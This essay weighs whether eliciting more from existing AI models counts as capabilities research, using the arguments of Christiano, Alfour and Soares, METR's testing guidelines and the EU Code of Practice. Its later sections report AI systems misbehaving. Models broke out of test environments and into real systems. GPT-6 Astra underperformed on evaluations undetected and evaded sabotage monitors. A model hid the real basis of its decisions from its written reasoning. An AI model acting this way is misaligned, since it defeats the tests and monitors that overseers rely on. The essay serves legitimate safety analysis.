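# Does eliciting more from existing AI models count as capabilities research?

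## What elicitation is and what "capabilities research" means

Capability elicitation is the practice of getting an existing AI model to do more of what it can do, through better prompts, tools, surrounding software, repeated attempts or a little further training. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful. Many people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, refuse to do, publish or fund capabilities research. Quite a few of them still practise elicitation, some to test models for dangerous abilities and some to get help with their own work. They disagree about whether elicitation counts as capabilities research.

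### How developers make and use a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple, connected computing units. During training, developers adjust the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the network predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network an immense amount of material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but only continues whatever document it is given. If the document is a question, the model may write an answer, or it may write more questions, because questions also follow one another in documents such as exam papers.

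Post-training is any training that comes after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce outputs, then reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, or an automatic check can test whether a sum or a program is right. Most people use models only after this stage, as assistants that respond to their messages.

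After training, the weights stay fixed and people use the model by giving it text, called a prompt. Companies usually build more software around the model, so the *Report* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A scaffold (or harness) is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model agent is a language model running inside a scaffold so that it can carry out multi-step tasks.

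According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used. Earlier gains had come mostly from larger models and more data. Work on existing models therefore affects the pace of AI more than it did when safety researchers first argued about it.

### Ways of getting more from a finished model

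Elicitation methods differ in how much they change the model. Some change only the prompt. A "few-shot" prompt, for instance, puts some solved problems before the one the model should solve. Someone who wants a base model to translate a menu can write three dishes in both English and French, then a fourth in English only, and the most likely continuation is the fourth dish in French.

A prompt can also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. The model then works out its conclusion from text that includes those steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this takes roughly ten times the computing power per answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until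 it is drowned. One system answered immediately and proposed a sugar cube, while another reasoned first, considering a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. Developers had trained the second system to reason, so step-by-step reasoning, which users once had to request in the prompt, now comes partly from post-training.

Steering interfaces give a person more control over what a model writes. Loom, built by the pseudonymous researcher Janus for the 2020 model GPT-3, displays text as a branching tree. The user generates several continuations from any point, prunes the poor ones and continues from the best. In *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay on using base models for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), Janus reports generating from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations before choosing one. Janus often wrote very little and steered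 the model mainly by choosing among its continuations.

With tools and scaffolds, software takes over some of that steering. A simple coding scaffold runs the program the model has just written, pastes the error message into the next prompt and lets the model try again. More elaborate scaffolds have the model hand sub-tasks to copies of itself and keep notes. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also lists setups where several instances of a model criticise each other's answers or debate them. All of these methods take substantial computing power. One coding agent in the survey by Davidson and colleagues used about 80 times as much as a plain answer.

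Selection can also be automatic. In one method that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, a second model (a "verifier") rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. The first model's weights do not change, but training the verifier takes about 0.05% of the original training compute. The ordering is therefore rough, and practitioners often combine several methods.

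Fine-tuning alters a model more deeply than other elicitation methods because it changes the weights. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested how well it recovers capabilities that a model has but does not show. The study trained language models to reveal certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit them without it. Fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompting worked passably, and a technique that manipulates the model's internal activity was ineffective. The experimenters knew the capabilities were there because they had hidden them. With an ordinary model, nobody knows this in advance, so a model that does better after fine-tuning may have learned something new. For the same reason, people dispute whether heavy reinforcement learning still counts as elicitation.

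### Elicitation as measurement

People who test models for danger need elicitation because a weak result can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers asked badly. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model doing and what it could do with better elicitation. When an interviewer for Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing* asked how confident a team could be that a capability was absent after a long and fruitless search, the answer was "Not very." Another participant said elicitation was still an art rather than a science.

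Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation by its purpose, as a procedure that sets an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task once it is in use. Testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, and their result is informative only if they are at least as capable as those people. Elicitation in this sense is a kind of safety testing. But companies also use the techniques Redwood Research lists (prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning) to improve their products, so it is hard to say whether elicitation counts as capabilities research.

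A large gap that persists across the field is an overhang, meaning unused capability that a little more effort could release quickly. Davidson and colleagues propose measuring improvements across different tests in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers apply a technique to a model trained with an amount of computing power *C*, record its new score, and estimate the amount *C′* that developers would have needed to reach that score by training alone. The gain is the ratio *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have. The model may not have improved as much on other tests, because a tool such as a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more training tends to help with most things.

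Capability elicitation is different from eliciting latent knowledge, a research problem that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, set out in 2021. That problem is how to get an AI system to honestly report what it knows. For example, a system guarding a diamond might work out that a thief has taken it and taped a photograph of it over the camera, but still report what a human looking at the screen would believe. Capability elicitation aims to get a model to perform well, which it can do while misreporting what it knows.

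### Why safety researchers avoid capabilities research

The usual reason is that anything that brings forward AI systems capable of overpowering humanity leaves fewer years to work out how to align them first. Nate Soares gives a numerical example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of that, 900 person-years split into five-year pieces that different people can do in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across the board) is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years earlier, all four long pieces will be unfinished, even if the work that sped it up also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel research.

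Soares offers this model as a simplification. He is arguing against researchers who say that a project advances capabilities but advances alignment more. This argument is called differential acceleration when it means speeding up abilities useful for safety more than abilities that bring danger closer. Soares thinks most such projects do net harm. Elicitation looks bad on his model because he counts observing how current systems behave as work that many people can do in parallel, while theory takes years. But the model counts against elicitation only if elicitation brings AGI nearer. One reader replied that the timing of AGI depends almost entirely on scaling, meaning ever larger models, and that research on prompts would not meaningfully change it. The same reader also counted work on making agents goal-directed as dangerous, and that includes a good deal of scaffolding.

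The size of any loss also depends on what other people would have done. If a company would have found the same prompting trick a month later, publishing it now loses a month at most. This difference from what would have happened anyway is the counterfactual effect. Some of the lost time may also return, because later progress is slower once the easy improvements have been used up; the share that returns is called the clawback.

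Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, turn the worry into a checklist for researchers. They want safety work to have few "capabilities externalities", meaning side effects that make AI generally more capable. They count clear externalities as some, but not decisive, evidence against a project. Their list of general capabilities includes reasoning, planning, carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness and access to the internet. A good prompt or scaffold improves several of these, so the checklist, read literally, counts against much elicitation, whatever the researcher's purpose.

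*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that because money and prestige already push people towards capabilities, the claim that some piece of capabilities work is necessary for alignment should have to meet a higher standard than other claims. This is a reason to be suspicious of people who defend their own elicitation work, but it does not settle whether they are wrong.

### Two definitions of capabilities research

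*Cyborgism* defines "capabilities research" in two ways. In the main text, it means research that directly improves the capabilities of AI systems and thereby brings people closer to training and deploying more powerful autonomous agents. The essay uses "autonomous agent" to mean a system that can usefully be described as having goals and choosing actions to reach them with little human help. A footnote acknowledges that people disagree about the term "capabilities research" and gives a more concrete test: "Does this research shorten the time we have left to robustly solve alignment?"

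The main definition and the footnote's test can give different answers even for a better proofreading prompt. Suppose a researcher finds wording that makes a model catch twice as many misprints. The system, prompt included, now proofreads better, and the prompt is the direct cause. On a plain reading of the main definition, this is very minor capabilities research. By the footnote's test it almost certainly is not, because catching more misprints won't help anyone build a dangerous agent sooner. A defender of the main definition can reply that "thereby" adds a condition, and that better proofreading brings no agent closer. That reply excludes the prompt, but it means that applying the definition requires a forecast about agents, when it had seemed to require only testing the system before and after the change.

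Work can also fall outside the main definition but under the footnote. A report might show, with no new technique, that an existing model can already do a week of office work. The report doesn't improve any system, so it falls outside the main definition. But if it leads investors to put billions into agents, it may shorten the time left, and then it falls under the footnote. People who hold different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a piece of work and still disagree about whether a safety researcher should do it.

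The footnote's test is closer to what worries people but harder to apply. *Cyborgism* concedes that the long-term effect of research is hard to predict, and the answer may change with the date, the audience and the number of others working on the same thing. The main definition is easier to use but leaves open what counts as improving a *system*. A scaffold makes the system more capable without changing the model inside it. That counts as AI progress if progress means what people can get done with AI, but not if it means better models.

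There are three main views on eliciting more from existing models. Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that finding out and sharing what existing models, including language model agents, can do reduces risk even if it also draws investment into AI. Gabriel Alfour argues in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) that models have large untapped capabilities and that research into drawing them out is itself relevant to capabilities, because techniques that work on weaker models will probably work on newer ones. *Cyborgism* argues that the danger depends on which capability is elicited and who uses it. It treats tools that extend a person's own thinking as safer and work that makes the model more of an agent as dangerous.

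## The view that elicitation measures existing models and should be shared

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written by Paul Christiano in July 2023, is the fullest defence of this view. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR, an independent non-profit), was testing whether existing models, and language model agents in particular, might be capable of causing a catastrophe. The team had to decide how much to publish and asked him to write the piece, though he spoke only for himself. He wanted the team to publish more than it did, including its test tasks, its results and plain discussion of what particular agents do well and badly. He would also publish details of agent design that slightly improve on the best existing agents, where these are hard to separate from the results. He argued mainly against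 people who worry about AI takeover, because most of the people he had met who believed that measuring general capabilities could do harm were in that group.

### What happens when people underestimate a model

Christiano first argues that AI companies need to know what their models can do. How heavily a company guards its model's weights depends on how much harm it thinks a thief could do with them, and so on what it believes the model can do. Even a careful company will trust test results it should doubt if its staff wrongly believe that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments need the same information. Christiano expects evidence of dangerous capabilities to be a very important driver of policy, unless a frightening accident comes first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent",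 and that it would matter most over the next few years, when surprise was the main danger.

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model fits what he wrote about developers. In September 2026 the company announced, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The safeguards listed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) include stricter isolation, encryption of the saved copies of the model, and an alignment test that the model has to pass before staff may use it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also had many research jobs involving Astra on hold in August until they could meet a tougher security standard. Because OpenAI was acting on its own tests, the episode is good evidence for measuring capabilities but much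 weaker evidence for publishing the measurements.

### Who learns from published results

Publication also informs the people who are speeding AI up. Investors who learn that models are better than they thought may put in more money, and researchers who learn exactly where models fail may fix the failures sooner. Christiano accepts both effects but thinks the benefit of publishing is much larger, mainly because the audiences differ. A written evaluation may teach a legislator a great deal, but it teaches little to people who work with language models every day and already know them well. The most enthusiastic builders were also already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so one more enthusiast would add less than the last. He thinks policy responds more to clarity and consensus.

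Christiano also doubts that any single influence can matter much, since progress depends on hardware, funding, talent, commercial demand and the quality of ideas. When people blame particular papers, products or publicity for large accelerations, he often feels that the alleged effects would add up to far more than the total variation to be explained. Recent gains had come mostly from scale and more efficient models, and developers did not need a detailed account of a model's weaknesses to achieve them. He guesses that about half of the lost time comes back later.

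From all this, Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He called this a "wild guess", and neither side of the ratio is based on a measurement. He had said earlier that the benefit was hard to quantify because increases in understanding are hard to measure. Someone who accepts his estimate of the benefit but thinks acceleration is twice as harmful as he supposed should still favour publishing. But the benefit exists only if somebody acts on the results, so anyone who thinks governments and companies will ignore them should not favour it.

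Christiano knew it might look suspicious that every consideration favoured the work of a team he had helped to start. He said he had backed the team because he already believed these things. He also thought a society that doesn't know what its AI systems can do may be badly unprepared, so he didn't accept that silence is the cautious default. He believed that most researchers who think about AI safety agreed with him, but said he would become more sceptical if a majority disagreed.

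One commenter accepted the argument about information but worried that companies might start competing for the best score on the team's tests to prove that they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the highest result on each task across all the models. A member of the team replied that the team had so far published only how many agents completed each task, which also makes it harder to compare models.

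### Why testers have to elicit

Sharing test results does little good if they are wrong, and a test without good elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. METR's 2024 guidelines for avoiding this give three reasons to elicit well. First, thieves, outside users or the company's own staff may fine-tune the model or otherwise improve it. Second, even if nobody can retrain a widely used model, a great many people will try different prompts and tools on it. Third, a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact, which is harder to hide when testers actively try to draw that ability out.

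In this procedure, testers practise on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final score. They begin with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They then put the model in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the output, and handle tasks too long for it to take in at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the testers use the one that performs best.

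Next they run the model on the development tasks and sort its failures by how easily more work would fix them. A "spurious" failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability. For example, the software may have cut off half the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Testers should fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the run where it went wrong, or count it as a success.

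A "real" failure has no obvious remedy. The model may reason badly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use something it read earlier in the task. Testers should make an honest attempt to fix such failures on the development set, by training or by better software, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. METR calls cases between spurious and real failures trade-offs. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on others. Testers can either treat trade-offs as spurious or work on them beforehand and accept the ones that remain.

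The score depends heavily on how testers distinguish spurious problems from real ones. METR counts a bad habit as spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct the mistake, and if the mistake keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, a model has a spurious problem if it always assumes its tasks are easier than they are, but a real one if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much budget a plan will use.

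After the final run, the testers check whether the score is misleading. A much better result on the development set than in the final run suggests that they have fitted the agent to the development tasks. If the score drops after they redo the faulty runs, they should suspect that somebody is gaming the test, because repairs ought only to help. They also run the procedure on a well-known model to check that the score is sensible. Finally, they explain why each imperfect run fell short and state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

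When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet done a full evaluation following them, and it described them as informed guesses. In a companion page on its testing resources, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures might take a lot of labour. Testers will overestimate the model if they excuse too many failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they treat easily fixable failures as real.

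By the end of testing, the testers have a better agent than they started with. One commenter on Christiano's essay suggested judging such work by its counterfactual effect, using the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that a user had told to destroy humanity. Testers who carefully imitate it in a controlled setting before a model's release add little danger if users will soon try the same thing, but those who build a better version than anyone would have tried may well add some. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance exactly what others will try.

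### Duties to elicit

The European Union now has a written standard for this kind of testing. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission, is one way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another way. The timetable allowed the Commission to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter covers only the providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such providers.

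The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, to avoid both under-elicitation and "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance by the model. The methods it names include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing power per answer. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might plausibly misuse the model, and they must reproduce the conditions in which customers will use it. Where appropriate, they should get the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. They should also get enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is, both of which are among METR's spurious failures. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks, and in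 most cases outside evaluators must also test the model.

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice, so the standard for testers rises whenever somebody publishes a better method. But companies report to the EU's AI Office under confidentiality rules, and they can show that a test is reproducible by releasing their elicitation techniques securely to the Office. The Code therefore supports Christiano on measurement but doesn't require anyone to publish the testers' methods.

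The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers reported, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records that testers adapted the computing power per answer in cyber tests, and that some tests on weapons of mass destruction gave the model five attempts. Such reports describe what a company did once and don't commit it to doing the same again. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, are worded in a way that makes elicitation necessary. OpenAI explains the Critical level for cyber capability in terms of what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a tester who withholds the tools cannot show that a model falls short of it. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that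 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so this wording may change.

Strong elicitation also carries a risk that Christiano left out of his 2023 argument. The same report describes several incidents in which models from leading companies got past safeguards and out of closed test environments. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability to attack computers need a test environment secure enough to contain it.

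### The argument from readable agents

Christiano's second reason for worrying less about acceleration applies only to language model agents. In 2023, each step such an agent took was text that a person could read and judge, and Christiano thought this made agents an unusually safe way to build a powerful system. The best-known example was AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal.

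Christiano argues that the agent picks steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so it tends to avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score, which removes a common cause of reward hacking, where a system earns the score without doing what its designers wanted. Better agents also let people reach any given level of usefulness with weaker models. That lowers the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal of its own. Christiano links that risk to the complexity of the model that developers train as a single unit, so he prefers to get capability from the structure around the model. He concludes that, at a fixed level of capability, the world is safer the more it relies on language model agents rather than larger models.

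Christiano tentatively guessed that improving the design of agents did more good than harm, but he remained ambivalent because success would draw money into AI as a whole. He would "strongly discourage" anyone from speeding up agents as a way of improving safety, since capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements and one more person would change little. Some readers took the essay as broader permission. One wrote that it had helped them to see scaffolding, prompting and post-training techniques as fine or even good to share, so long as they didn't add to the model's opaque reasoning. Christiano himself had proposed sharing design details mainly as a by-product of publishing results.

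### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that this picture of agents was too narrow. Breaking tasks into readable pieces barely helped the models of the day, he wrote, and AutoGPT did not work. He expected developers to get better agents by using reinforcement learning to train them on whole tasks in complicated environments, without prescribing the steps. An agent trained this way can plan internally, where nobody can read its plans. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways AI could develop for anyone trying to align it. He suggested that Christiano make clear that he favoured one technique for building agents, not agents in general.

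Christiano answered that the evidence so far pointed towards systems that imitate human steps of thought and combine them. Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning, and they seemed to have learned this almost entirely by copying people. He offered to bet on this view, and predicted that the gap between a model's instant answers and its answers with written reasoning and tools would keep growing. He also predicted that even models trained end to end would go on using steps that people could at least superficially understand, and guessed that such training would make only a marginal difference to performance. Habryka predicted that as models grew more capable, their written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to what they were doing, and that an internal equivalent would replace it.

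Another reader brought up Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its developers had removed parts of its scaffold one at a time and found that the parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but still expected that OpenAI, if it wanted to solve such a problem, would rely mostly on reinforcement learning and add only a simple scaffold. Christiano revised the essay to make clear that he was defending a better understanding of agents and their scaffolds, not better methods of training them end to end.

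### How the premise has aged

Habryka was closer to the truth about training. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with making agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 possible, because companies could not make agents reliable through next-word prediction alone. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the difference is marginal.

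Christiano's prediction that the steps would stay readable held up better for a while. Models trained this way still wrote out a chain of thought, and developers found it useful. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring this reasoning helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, and several of its researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

A model can also write readable reasoning that leaves out the real basis for its decision. *Do models say what they learn?* used reinforcement learning to teach a small chat model to decide loan applications by a crude rule, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. This was one small model on an artificial task, so the result doesn't show how common such omissions are.

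The most important evidence so far came with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes the model card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, as describing a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

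OpenAI cautioned that most of the findings come from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The company saw no evidence that the model was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Still, the trend runs against Christiano's premise, and other developers may take it further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped" processing, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. They were less concerned that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

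A weaker model in a better scaffold may still be safer than a model that is equally capable on its own, but developers instead trained stronger models to be agents. An improvement in "agents" therefore no longer means an improvement in the readable structure around a model. The finding on deliberate underperformance also matters for evaluators. METR's method works best when a failure comes from a bug, a habit or a real limit, and a deliberate failure could look like any of these. When a model's reasoning is less readable, evaluators have a greater need for good tests of behaviour but fewer ways to check those tests.

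The argument about information does not depend on how developers build agents. One commenter made this point in 2023, agreeing with the essay on the value of understanding capabilities but feeling much less sure that faster progress on agents was harmless. Christiano replied that either argument was enough to justify sharing evaluation results, and that the sections on information were probably more important. Habryka himself thought that sharing information about capabilities was still good overall. Someone who accepts only the argument about information would still count the small improvements in agent design released with the results as harms, and what people learn from the results would have to outweigh each one.

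## The view that elicitation is capabilities research

Christiano's argument assumes that competent testers can find out roughly what a model can do, and that the techniques they develop in the process do little harm. Alfour rejects both assumptions. He co-founded the AI company Conjecture and advises the campaign group ControlAI, according to *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with him. His sharpest accusation is against the organisations that test models, and he made it in the comments beneath his short essay on the overhang.

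### Why an overhang would undermine safety plans

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, nobody knew about most of the abilities it is now known to have. Users and researchers found them over the following years by writing better prompts, building scaffolds and studying the model's internals. Alfour says he saw the same thing while working with open-source models at Conjecture. A reader asked him which abilities had surprised people most, and a good list would be the best evidence for this part of his argument.

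Alfour believes today's leading models also have a lot of undiscovered capability, because competition pushes their developers to build the next model instead of studying the one they have. He thinks a developer would leave much less undiscovered if it started on a new generation only when it was confident that it had got everything it could out of the current one.

This matters because in many safety plans, a developer promises to add safeguards, or to stop, when its models' test scores reach a threshold. Suppose a company has promised to stop when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and better elicitation would add 20 points to any score. The company will stop only when its model can really complete 70%. Alfour expects people to underestimate the gap because, he says, they tend to assume that whatever they don't know about doesn't exist. Commenters disputed the gap's size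 and whether it is still growing, but a plan that leaves no margin acts too late even if the gap is modest.

The obvious remedy is to find the hidden capabilities first. Alfour thinks this research is "directly capabilities relevant", since many of the techniques will probably carry over to newer models. He introduces the point with "Sadly", because he would like people to have the knowledge but thinks producing it makes AI more powerful.

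### Whether the techniques carry over

That last step depends on how well techniques transfer from one model to the next. Step-by-step reasoning, which moved from prompts into training, is the clearest case in Alfour's favour. One commenter described another possible case. Cursor, a coding program from an outside company, gives models its own tools for working with files, and the commenter's impression was that Anthropic had deliberately trained its models to use them. Those models then did much better in Cursor than OpenAI's models did before GPT-5. If the commenter is right, an outsider's scaffold influenced what a leading developer trained for.

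Another commenter objected that elicitation is often not general. Someone has to work out a detailed prompt for a particular task, and in doing so supplies some of the reasoning. A prompt that explains how to fill in one country's tax form won't help anyone build a stronger agent, though a method that lets a model keep track of its goal over several days of work probably will. Alfour claims only that "many" techniques carry over, so he can accept the objection, but his argument then covers only general techniques, not elicitation as a whole.

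Elicitation could also speed up AI by showing people what it is good for. *AGI in sight*, an essay from early 2023, argues for slowing the race to AGI and blames GPT-3 and then ChatGPT for much of its start. ChatGPT was largely an existing model with some further training and a chat window. If this history is right, a better way of using a model can change the pace of the whole field. But ChatGPT was a product with a vast audience, and few evaluations reach nearly as many people.

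### The dilemma for evaluators

Alfour had told another reader that AI Village, a public project in which AI agents operate computers through a graphical browser, should not get 4% of the world's spending on alignment. The reader had asked whether he thought METR should get less money too. In the comments on his essay, Alfour replied that both groups are bad "on their own terms", quite apart from their failure to campaign for a pause. His argument runs as follows:

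1. A group that tests models in public either draws out the capabilities that matter or misses some of them.
2. If it misses some, people become more confident than they should be that things are fine.
3. If it draws them out, it is competing in public to get the most from existing models, and so it amplifies them.
4. Both results are harmful, so the group does harm however well it tests.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first is hard to dispute. A group might do both kinds of harm at once, by publishing a technique that helps builders while missing what engineers will discover three years later. Alfour sets a very high standard for avoiding false confidence, since evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than the AI engineers of today and of the next two, five or ten years.

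### Whether weak tests create false confidence

Several commenters agreed that AI Village was probably not getting the best out of its models. One guessed that people had spent at least ten times as many working hours on the scaffold of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, as on AI Village's. Another warned against comparing the two directly, because models are generally worse at operating a browser than at writing code. Anthropic similarly thought that better prompts and easier tools would probably have prevented many of the mistakes one of its models made while running a small shop in Project Vend.

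Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, including evaluations, shares some of this worry. It has said that capability evaluations are not on track for the role people expect them to play. It called for more demanding tests of AI agents, partly because models were already scoring at or near the top of some existing tests. Alfour sees this weakness as a reason to stop funding the testers, but the foundation wants to pay for better tests.

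One defence is to report the result as a lower bound. If a group says that a model can do *at least* certain tasks, its statement stays true whatever anyone discovers later. A lower bound can justify adding safeguards, but it cannot justify leaving them out. Readers become falsely confident when they treat it as an upper limit, and threshold policies encourage that mistake because they let a company carry on as long as the score stays below the threshold. The label therefore protects people only if the company also sets its threshold low enough to allow for what the evaluators missed.

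It is hard to say how much to allow for better elicitation. One commenter suggested looking at the kinds of task that developers have trained their models on heavily, then assuming that better elicitation could get the models to do just as well on messier work. A critic replied that this rough bound is useful but falls well short of assurance. The critic argued that current testing methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, and that they may get worse gradually rather than fail at the moment a model begins to deceive people, so each failure could look ordinary. The critic called this argument new and did not hold it strongly, but it deserves some weight because GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

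The margin also depends on who controls the model. If a model runs only on a company's own computers, the company can retest it and tighten the safeguards whenever someone finds a better elicitation technique. But a company cannot take back weights it has published, as one reader of Alfour's essay pointed out, so the tests have to allow for every technique that people will discover while the model is in use. Alfour's standard of five or ten years is reasonable for such models but too strict for one that its developer can withdraw.

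It may also be possible to rely less on the tests. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tells Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has funded evaluation work, that he would assume every model can escape its developer's control and copy itself, so that safety never depends on those things being difficult. He calls this partly a conservative assumption. The assumption avoids Alfour's dilemma wherever the precautions are practical to apply to every model, because a low test score can't make anyone careless. It works less well for biological weapons, because assuming that every model can help build one would mean keeping even very weak models from the public. Somebody still has to find out which models can help.

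### Whether strong tests amplify AI

The premise about amplification applies only when elicitation methods are made public. A group can elicit as much capability as possible and publish only the score, much as METR's predecessor did in 2023. A reader of Alfour's essay gave the extreme example of someone finding a strange prompt that gets even GPT-3 to explain how to make a new biological weapon. The reader said it would be very useful to convince policymakers of this while keeping the prompt secret.

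Even if the method is kept secret, a surprisingly high score can still encourage investors and competitors, an effect that Christiano accepted. Secrecy also means outsiders have to trust the score, because they can't repeat the test or check it for mistakes. A regulator or a second team could check the method in confidence, much as the EU's Code of Practice allows. Alfour's argument leaves out this option. Confidential checking keeps the technique from spreading, though a strong test might still speed up AI in other ways.

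Commenters also doubted that an evaluator's techniques would make much difference. One wrote that METR's elicitation was "dwarfed by OpenAI doing post-training". METR had worked hard to raise models' scores on its own tests and had beaten many commercial scaffolds, although some of those were worse than a very basic one. Even so, the commenter said, it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. If that is right, AI would have advanced at about the same pace without METR's work.

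A small team like METR can still produce a fairly good estimate of a model's capabilities without adding much to what companies know, even though its efforts are so much weaker than a developer's that it might be expected to underestimate the model. Evaluators normally test a model after its developer has post-trained it, so they start with most of the benefit of that work. They are likely to miss whatever people do to the model afterwards, so the estimate will become too low as techniques improve.

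Alfour thinks arguments of this kind rely too much on the idea that somebody must already be doing the work. When a critic asked what current models could do that nobody was getting them to do, Alfour answered that in three years people will know far more about using models, just as they know far more now than they did three years ago. His answer is a good reason to expect an overhang but a weaker reason to blame evaluators for reducing it, because on his own account the companies and their users will make most of those discoveries anyway.

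### Soares's doubt about acting on the results

Soares disputes the benefits of measurement more than he objects to its side effects. In 2023 he replied to Ajeya Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, which asked people in the field whether funding better measurements of language models would do more good than harm. He saw a good chance that evaluations would give a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. Even if they succeeded, he wrote, there wouldn't really be anything to do about the results.

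Soares didn't think anyone had a workable plan for the day when tests show that dangerous capabilities have arrived. He predicted that people would either carry on into disaster, for instance by training against the tools that are supposed to reveal what a model is doing, or realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for another route to advanced technology. That route could be a very different method of building AI, or even whole-brain emulation, in which a computer runs a copy of a human brain. Given that outlook, he would much rather put the effort into hard limits on present methods straight away.

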